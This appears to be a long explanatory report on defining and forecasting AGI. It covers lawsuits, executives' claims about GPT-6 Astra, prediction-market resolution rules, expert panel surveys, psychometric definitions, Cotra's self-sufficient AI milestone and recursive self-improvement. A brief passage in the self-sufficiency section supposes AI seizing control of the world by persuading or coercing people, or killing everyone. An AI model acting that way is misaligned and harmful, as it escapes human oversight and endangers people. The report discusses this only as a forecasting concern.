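Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, xAI, tried to get a court to decide whether AGI had arrived. In his first complaint, filed in 2024, he claimed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was already AGI and therefore fell outside the exclusive licence that OpenAI had granted Microsoft in September 2020. The Decoder noted that he made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know at first hand. His evidence included the assertion that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person, though The Decoder pointed to benchmarks on which its reasoning was weak.

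Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* quotes Musk's request for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". A later complaint, reproduced in legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, added GPT-4o and OpenAI's next generation of models. OpenAI denied that any of them was AGI. The developer was playing down its own product while a competitor insisted on how good it was, the reverse of their usual positions. Each position suited the side that took it, because a finding that GPT-4 was AGI would have undermined OpenAI's most important commercial deal.

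In May 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and press accounts of the verdict mention no ruling on whether GPT-4 or any other model was AGI. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that he had three years to sue and had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's findings. The claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged breach of a charitable trust failed along with the claim against OpenAI, according to The Verge Today's *Jury verdict musk v altman openai trial* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

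A court has advantages as a resolver because it is independent of the developer, can compel the developer to hand over internal documents, and has to give reasons. But judges normally decide only what they need to, and here the dates were enough to end the case. GPT-4 was also more than three years old by the time of the verdict, so forecasters would have learned very little about the systems of 2026 from a ruling on it.

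### "The AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

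In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently gone further and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Forecasters therefore could not have relied on a single view from OpenAI's leaders, since Brockman thought AGI had probably arrived and Altman thought the term hardly mattered.

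Jensen Huang of Nvidia was much less hesitant, writing on X on September 6, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the head of the data-centre builder Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Both men were promoting their own part in the achievement. Crusoe built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, and Huang's post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

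Roytburg counted two earlier declarations of AGI by Huang. The March discussion included a rough standard, an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, but his September post gave none. TechSpot reported that he had also dismissed the milestone as senseless on a recent earnings call. Anyone using Huang's statements to date the arrival of AGI would have to choose one of the three declarations, and the choice could move the date by at least six months.

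### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, because demand for Nvidia's chips depends partly on what people believe AI can do. Huang's claim therefore needs other evidence, although his incentive doesn't make it false.

Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing a screenplay good enough to win an Oscar, following a film well enough to laugh in the right places, and mastering a new video game within hours. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence that a system was general. The list is much more specific than anything Brockman or Huang offered, but it requires more than ordinary human ability. Very few well-educated adults could win an Oscar for a screenplay,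 although Roytburg presents the list as a concrete account of what such an adult can do.

AGI Society compared Astra with the many tests proposed since Turing's and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. The proof may be informative about OpenAI's research, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

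OpenAI's own results for Astra were uneven. It solved 97.6% of the research-level mathematics problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. The last two scores matter more under the charter's definition, because far more people operate computers for a living than do research mathematics. But even these scores don't show whether Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work, since a benchmark task is usually shorter and better specified than a job.

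### Two scores for one model

Brockman supported his remarks with Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI's launch page lists as 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also measured a score of 62.7%. Both figures are genuine, and the difference comes from how the software around the model handled its memory.

In ARC-AGI-3, a system enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions in words. It has to try actions, work out how the environment behaves, infer the goal and then reach it. This takes many steps, during which the harness keeps sending the model new requests. ARC Prize's standard harness, which gave the lower score, works the same way for every company's models. The adapter that gave the higher score kept the model's reasoning state between requests, so the model could still use conclusions from earlier moves.

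The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because no model gets a special setup. The adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well, which is how many customers would want to use it. A developer announcing a milestone will naturally quote the adapter score, which is higher. That score is accurate, but a reader who knows only that figure could easily overestimate Astra's lead over models tested with the standard harness.

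Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize explicitly declined to make that claim. It described Astra as meaningful progress toward generalisation, and found that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He expected people would still find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't.

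### What investors made of it

Investors also have money at stake, but they lose it if they believe a false announcement. When American markets reopened on September 8, after the holiday weekend, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company with close ties to OpenAI, rose 15%. Investors seem to have concluded that Astra was good for OpenAI's partners, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AGI had arrived.

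Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a messy guide and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be a better one. His rule of thumb is that each additional percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected the 5% or 10% annual growth that some AI executives talk about, long-term rates should be far higher. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks.

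This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect an imminent economic explosion. It is weaker evidence about whether Astra was AGI, since investors might have accepted Brockman's view and still doubted that AGI in his sense would raise growth much.

### Would the remarks settle a forecasting question?

These statements almost certainly wouldn't resolve the Metaculus question through its developer route, because Brockman mentioned none of the four conditions. The question stayed open after both men had spoken. The launch demonstrations, which included laying out a circuit board and booking a tennis court, were all done in software and gave no reason to think that Astra could build a model car.

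Prediction markets on company announcements are a closer fit, because they require no particular ability. Their rules differ in small ways that matter here.

| Question | What has to happen | Price of Yes, with date of copy |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, in "specific, explicit phrasing" | 28% before 2027 (spring 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source | 15% before 2027 (April 2026) |
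| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | 12% by the end of 2026 (June 2026) |
| Manifold, OpenAI | OpenAI makes an official public announcement claiming AGI | 12% before 2027 (March 2026) |

The Kalshi rules come from copies on other sites, so Kalshi's full terms may contain more detail. Octagon AI reproduces the rule for the general question, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the one for the question about OpenAI. The Polymarket rule comes from Struct, which tracks trades on that platform, and the last row comes from Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*.

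Huang's statement was explicit enough for any of these questions, but he doesn't represent OpenAI, and he didn't claim that Nvidia itself had achieved AGI. Brockman, who does represent OpenAI, wasn't explicit enough, at least for Kalshi's general question. "Welcome to the AGI era" is a slogan, and "I think it might be about this model" is a guess about how people will see Astra later.

Polymarket's question is harder to judge. A trader holding Yes could argue that Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is plainly an official representative, and that he said at an official briefing that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. The rule also accepts a consensus of credible reporting, and the Axios headline attributed the phrase to OpenAI itself. A trader holding No would reply that Brockman gave his personal opinion and left the verdict to users, which isn't how a company announces an achievement. The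 argument for No seems better, but the argument for Yes isn't absurd.

Polymarket settles disagreements between traders through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody else posts a bond to dispute it, in which case holders of UMA's digital tokens can vote. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the question as having multiple sources and no tie-break. If OpenAI's official publications made no claim and most newspapers reported one, the voters would have to decide which source mattered more. In the Cardi B dispute, two platforms settled the same public event differently even though it had been widely watched.

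As far as is known, Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold have not ruled on the September remarks. Two earlier questions offer only easy precedents, because neither required a resolver to interpret remarks by a senior executive who partly claimed AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted statements from key executives and resolved "No" in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 without such a claim. Polymarket's version for 2025 had the same wording as its successor, and late trades valued "No" at 99.9 cents.

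A question's author can reduce this problem by specifying the form of the statement. A clarification to one Manifold market's xAI option requires an authorised representative to claim explicitly that the company has achieved or developed AGI, in a blog post, a press release or a post from a verified account. A resolver applying that rule to OpenAI could disregard remarks at a briefing unless the company put them in writing. Kalshi's general question also accepts reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which are better evidence because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them.

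### What an announcement is worth as evidence

The prices of these contracts are easy to mistake for the probability of AGI. They also include the chance that a company will claim AGI without having it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will have a system meeting its charter definition by the end of a given year. Suppose also that it would announce AGI with a probability of 60% if it had such a system and 20% if it didn't. The chance of an announcement is

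0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24,

or 24%. Three quarters of that comes from false claims. After seeing an announcement, a forecaster should raise the probability that the system is real from 10% to 0.06 / 0.24, or 25%, which still leaves it unlikely.

The contract could change these numbers substantially. If OpenAI expected an independent panel to reject a false claim, its probability of making one might drop from 20% to 5%. The chance of an announcement would then be only 10.5%, but an announcement would raise the probability of a real AGI system to about 57%. Without a panel, a contract that let OpenAI escape its obligations by declaring AGI would have raised the probability of a false claim.

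Since April 2026, declaring AGI has had no known effect on Microsoft's rights. This change removed one motive for a false claim, but it also removed the panel and Microsoft's reason to contest such a claim. Brockman could speculate about AGI in front of reporters because his words no longer had obvious contractual consequences. Publicity, recruitment and investor interest remain reasons to claim AGI.

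Announcements can also come too late. The internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, so anyone who accepted Brockman's opinion of Astra would presumably have to call that model AGI too. Astra existed before September 3, and OpenAI had delayed its release for additional safety testing. A company announces a system when it is ready to talk about it, which may be months after its staff have started using it.

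## Matching human professionals, as judged by expert panels

A panel of outside experts, rather than the company that sells a system, can decide whether it is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on such a panel in 2025 but didn't disclose what it would test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute has been more open than OpenAI and Microsoft, publishing both LEAP's definition of AGI and the share of panellists who must agree that AGI exists.

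### The LEAP definition

The definition comes from LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, whatever the sector, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning someone better than about nine in ten colleagues. It has to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
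- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post summarises the definition differently, as beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The best performer in a profession sets a much higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "vast majority" drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation. These differences may be why other accounts of the question disagree. The two conditions above are the definition given in the institute's main text.

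The word "every" makes the definition demanding. A system that beat strong professionals on 98% of the tasks in law, accounting and programming, but on only 85% of those in psychotherapy, would not be AGI. The 2025 baseline makes the definition a little easier to meet, because the human standard can't rise as professionals start working with AI. However, a panellist in 2040 would need good records of what a strong tax lawyer could do in 2025.

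The cost limit is fairly generous. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, the system can cost up to $300 to do an hour of the analyst's work. But outsiders usually see only the price, and a developer can sell below cost to win customers. A developer could also delay the trigger by keeping its best system for internal use, since only a commercially available system counts.

The required quality of work matters as much as the range of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. In spring 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at over 70%. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

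The study set a much lower standard than LEAP, so its figures are further from LEAP's 90% than they seem. It counted "minimally sufficient" work as a success, such as a memo that a manager would just about accept, whereas LEAP's standard is work that beats a strong professional's. The study also covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, and an average across tasks can hide an occupation where AI does badly. An AI system could therefore become useful in most offices many years before it met LEAP's definition.

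### A verdict by majority vote

Nobody could realistically test a system in every occupation, so LEAP leaves the decision to its panellists. It asks how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming a majority does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047. The post reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys, but it doesn't give a separate count for the AGI question.

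The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. It leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees before 2100. For a forecaster who gave exactly the median answers, the overall chance by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. The chance by 2065 would be 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so an even chance would come somewhere between the two, around 2057. This is only a rough conversion, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

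Forecasting a vote also mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the voters. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how this affected an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They also think that the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really was rapid, and 20% if it wasn't. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" should then be

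0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36,

or 36%, well above the 23% that they actually believe.

The earlier question also caused confusion by asking what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid". The institute's report mistakenly presented the average answer, 23%, as the experts' probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question too. The institute corrected the report after titotal and another forum user pointed out the error. The 2026 question on AGI avoids this confusion by asking directly for a probability, but the answers still depend on what people expect of the panel.

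The institute's researchers had good reasons for asking how the panel would vote. They can count votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of a stubborn panellist called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens but may still predict his colleagues' votes well. As titotal replied, a single answer can't separate a person's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel. Someone who says 50% may be unsure about AI, or may be sure about AI and think the panel votes at random. It would be better to ask people for both their own probability of the event and their forecast of the vote.

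A panel vote on whether AGI has arrived gives a clear result even when the evidence is messy. In a panel of 300, the criterion is met when the 151st member agrees. But the recorded date is the year the majority agrees, which may be well after the first qualifying system appears. Members may need a year or two to see how a system performs in unfamiliar occupations. Barnett's Metaculus question avoids this delay by using the date the system was first publicly reported, even if the verdict comes later.

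It is also unclear who would vote. The institute introduced LEAP as a three-year project, but the question runs until 2100. If the panel continues, most of its members in 2050 will probably be people who aren't on it now. If it ends, someone will have to choose a successor, and that choice could affect the answer.

### Who sits on the panel

People who work closely with AI seem to expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. More than half of the staff thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. For a Nobel-level discovery by AI in the same period, the figures were 91% and 39%.

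A panel drawn from AI companies would therefore probably declare AGI earlier than one drawn from the wider workforce, but this doesn't show which panel would be right. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they chose to work there, have a stake in its success, and do work that suits current AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. LEAP mixes industry leaders with economists and policy researchers, so it depends less on any one group than a developer's own committee would.

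Experts were still far from unanimous in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. If each of them concluded by their predicted date that AGI had arrived, a majority would agree within five years, decades before LEAP's median. But the survey was small, and its definition required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it is weak evidence about how LEAP's members would vote under their stricter definition.

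LEAP's recent record gives some reason to think its dates are too late. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members when he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. The eighth survey asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

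These errors concern mathematics and software, where progress has been unusually fast, but the AGI question requires success in every non-physical occupation. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A reasonable adjustment would move LEAP's date earlier, but by less than the mathematics errors alone would suggest. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out. Metaculus forecasters moved their median date about two years earlier that autumn, and LEAP's members may have changed their minds too.

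### Every task or every occupation

Experts can give very different dates for what looks like the same event. The clearest evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. The surveys contain two questions about machines that outperform human workers.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

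The 2023 survey gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for HLMI moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098. The gap was still 56 years, down from about a century in 2022.

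*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, can't fully explain the gap but offers several possible reasons, starting with differences in how the survey presented the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also had to forecast the automation of several specific jobs before they answered the question about full automation. Thinking about what a surgeon or a shop assistant does may make full automation seem further away.

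Some respondents may also have thought that "occupations" included physical work while "tasks" didn't. Others may have assumed, despite the instructions, that full automation required employers to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist report written for decision-makers, makes this mistake when it says that the estimate for full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. A researcher completing a long survey could probably make it too.

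Todd reports that respondents to the 2024 survey also gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is 12 years after their forecast for machines doing every task better than people, even though solving such a problem is one of those tasks. Respondents evidently didn't base their HLMI date on when machines would master the hardest tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which still awaits full validation. If the proof holds up, the forecast for the mathematics problem was about 28 years too late.

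Even the headline dates depend partly on the analysts' judgment. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers and then combined the curves. Suppose someone gave a 5% chance within ten years, 10% within twenty and 20% within fifty. None of these answers is near 50%, so the date at which this person reaches 50% would depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A date such as 2116 can therefore look much more precise than the answers it is based on.

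The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. According to Portfolio, the authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If these researchers share the expectations of Anthropic's staff, including more of them would have produced earlier dates. The answers were also almost two years old when they appeared.

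HLMI and full automation are useful for asking people what they expect, but neither makes a good trigger without further rules. Both depend on what machines could do, and a machine that could replace every accountant might be feasible long before anyone built it. The surveys also don't specify who decides when such machines have become feasible. LEAP's definition is easier to use because it requires a system on the market and a vote.

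### The abilities of a well-educated adult

A panel could avoid judging hundreds of occupations by testing the mental abilities that people use in all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its framework uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Researchers developed the theory by looking for patterns in people's scores across many tests.

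The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and then into narrower ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They derived ten domains from the rest and made each worth 10% of an AGI score, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

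| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits | 2% | 4% |
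| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new events later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech and keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029, but this projection is unreliable because the gains all came from seven domains. The scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't change, and long-term memory storage stayed at zero. On this definition, AGI arrives when the last domain reaches full marks, and the total gives little information about when that will happen.

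Hendrycks and colleagues are not known to have published scores for any model released in 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still used the scores from the original paper. GPT-5 is therefore the latest model with a known official score, more than a year after its release.

Several critics object to averaging scores across domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its speed would earn nine points toward AGI even though it couldn't retain anything new from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine domains would score 90% even if it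 couldn't form new memories.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%. That reflects its missing memory but hides all its progress in the other domains. A better report would give the lowest domain score alongside the average.

The objection matters less for the trigger than for measuring progress, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100% with any kind of average. But a forecaster may want a lower threshold, since a system could become generally capable years before it earned full marks on such a long list of tests. If the threshold were 90%, a system with no long-term memory storage could qualify under the arithmetic mean.

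A resolver would also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Reynolds points out that current models can imitate lasting memory by keeping a huge amount of text in their context window or by looking things up in an external store. A customer may not care how the system remembers, but a psychologist testing its underlying abilities would. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the software around a model can change a result.

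*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar problem, because the definition doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. The paper also praises the fixed list of domains, which a developer can't narrow after seeing where its model does badly. Hendrycks and colleagues left the choice of test questions more open, so anyone can assess the tasks by hand and use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train on one fixed set of questions, but two honest assessors could give the same model different scores.

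The definition covers "human-level AI", as distinct from "economy-level AI", and isn't presented as a predictor of automation. It leaves out the specialised know-how that many jobs require, such as the medical training a well-educated adult would need to diagnose patients. A system could therefore score 100% and fall far short of LEAP's definition, though its ability to learn and remember might let it pick up a profession quickly.

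### A population that could survive without people

At the start of 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone. This milestone doesn't involve comparing AI with professionals. The population would consist of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they need. It would qualify if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

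At first, the systems would have to keep themselves running by repairing the power grid and replacing worn-out chips. They might make extra copies of themselves for a while by improving their software, but eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and construct buildings and power supplies for them. In the long run, the systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms, and make new scientific discoveries.

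Cotra thinks that an AI population that could carry on for centuries after every human died is a more concrete and less debatable milestone than AGI. People can interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" so differently that they argue about words without noticing, but they are much less likely to misunderstand this milestone. She thinks that such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd, which would show that they disagree with her about the future as well as about the meaning of "AGI".

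The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run power stations but people still did the repairs, the AI population might not survive without those people. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra treats this as an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a long delay can accept her definition but disagree with her forecast.

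Even with a clear definition, the event would be hard to verify. Nobody can remove all the people to see what happens, so even a clairvoyant who saw every detail of the real world would have to infer what would happen without them. Cotra herself expects an ambiguous period when AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, but a few people still help. Experts would have to judge whether those people were essential. A stock of spare parts could also make the AI population look self-sufficient for years before the parts ran out.

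On the other hand, a company would find it much harder to conceal a self-sufficient population than a powerful model, because mines, chip factories and power stations are large and many suppliers and officials know about them. It could more easily overclaim, for example by advertising a factory as fully automated while relying on contractors for difficult repairs.

The biggest weakness of self-sufficiency as a milestone is that AI could have major effects before reaching it. AI could transform office work and scientific research while people still maintained the power grid. It could even take control of the world without being self-sufficient, if it persuaded or forced people to do the physical work. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. Her milestone suits her concern, which is whether AI could kill everyone, because AIs that still needed people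 would destroy themselves by killing them. A government that wanted time to prepare for changes in employment would need a much earlier milestone.

Forecasters could get an earlier signal by asking about parts of the process. For example, they could ask when a chip factory will first operate for six months with nobody on site and robots making all the repairs. An inspector could check that without having to imagine what would happen if humans died out.

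## Recursive self-improvement as the trigger

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is usually pictured as AI systems building more capable successors, with each generation speeding up the development of the next. It requires AI to take over only the research that produces the next generation of AI, whereas a self-sufficient AI population would have to run mines, factories and power stations.

Many forecasters now predict when some stage of this process will happen, either alongside predicting AGI or instead of it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a model of when AI will do nearly all AI research and development (R&D). A commenter on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a median of early 2031 for "full automation of AI R&D", then moved to slightly longer timelines after thinking more carefully.

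One reason to use recursive self-improvement as the trigger is that forecasters only have to consider one kind of work at a handful of companies, without agreeing on whether AI can match a psychotherapist or build a model car. The better reason is probably that most other milestones will come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, so a forecast for any of them already includes a guess about recursive self-improvement.

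Recursive self-improvement is a difficult trigger to use because it has no obvious starting point. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and AI researchers have used AI tools for years. AI takes over one task at a time, and a company may give it more work one month and less the next. Forecasters would have to choose a definition before they could name the day recursive self-improvement began.

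### Three versions of the event

The idea is older than the term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) distinguished recursive self-improvement from the ordinary kind by requiring a system that "gets better at getting better". People now use the term for at least three different things:

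- Assisted research: AI helps people do AI research faster.
- Automated research: AI can do all of the research without people.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress speeds up because of AI's own contribution, even if companies stop adding staff and computing power.

AI-assisted research has already happened. A pseudonymous newsletter post, *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He was describing researchers and models working together to build the next models. A forecaster whose criterion is automated research would be wrong to count his remark as meeting it.

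The definition of self-sustaining acceleration comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who think people often confuse such acceleration with automated research. Good's argument goes straight from automated research to acceleration. But AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress if each new discovery was much harder than the last. Acceleration could also begin while people were still doing some of the work, if AI's help was valuable enough.

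### What partial automation can achieve

Suppose that AI speeds up a share s of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does that share k times faster. The whole job then goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster, a result that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In the denominator, 1 − s is the time for the work that AI hasn't sped up, and s/k is the shortened time for the rest.

If researchers spend eight weeks of a ten-week project writing and fixing code, s is 0.8. With AI doing that work ten times faster, it takes 0.8 weeks, but the other two weeks stay the same. The project then takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

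Making AI better at coding soon adds little to the overall speed-up. If AI sped up its 80% of the work by a factor of a hundred instead of ten, the overall speed-up would rise only from 3.6 to 4.8. If its share grew to 95%, still at ten times the speed, the overall speed-up would reach 6.9, and the maximum possible would rise from 5 to 20. That limit disappears only when AI speeds up all of the work, so speeding up the last few percent can matter more than all the earlier improvements.

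The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, which they probably won't. If writing code takes almost no effort, they may write ten versions of a program where they used to write one. Some of the extra code will help, but much of it will be less useful than the code they would have written anyway.

The same arithmetic explains why making employees faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Suppose half the time needed for progress is human work and half is waiting for computers to finish experiments. For progress to go 1.7 times faster overall, the human work would have to go about 5.7 times faster. A forecaster who reads that AI has brought a "1.7x speed-up" therefore needs to know whether the figure describes employees or progress.

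### The AI Futures milestones

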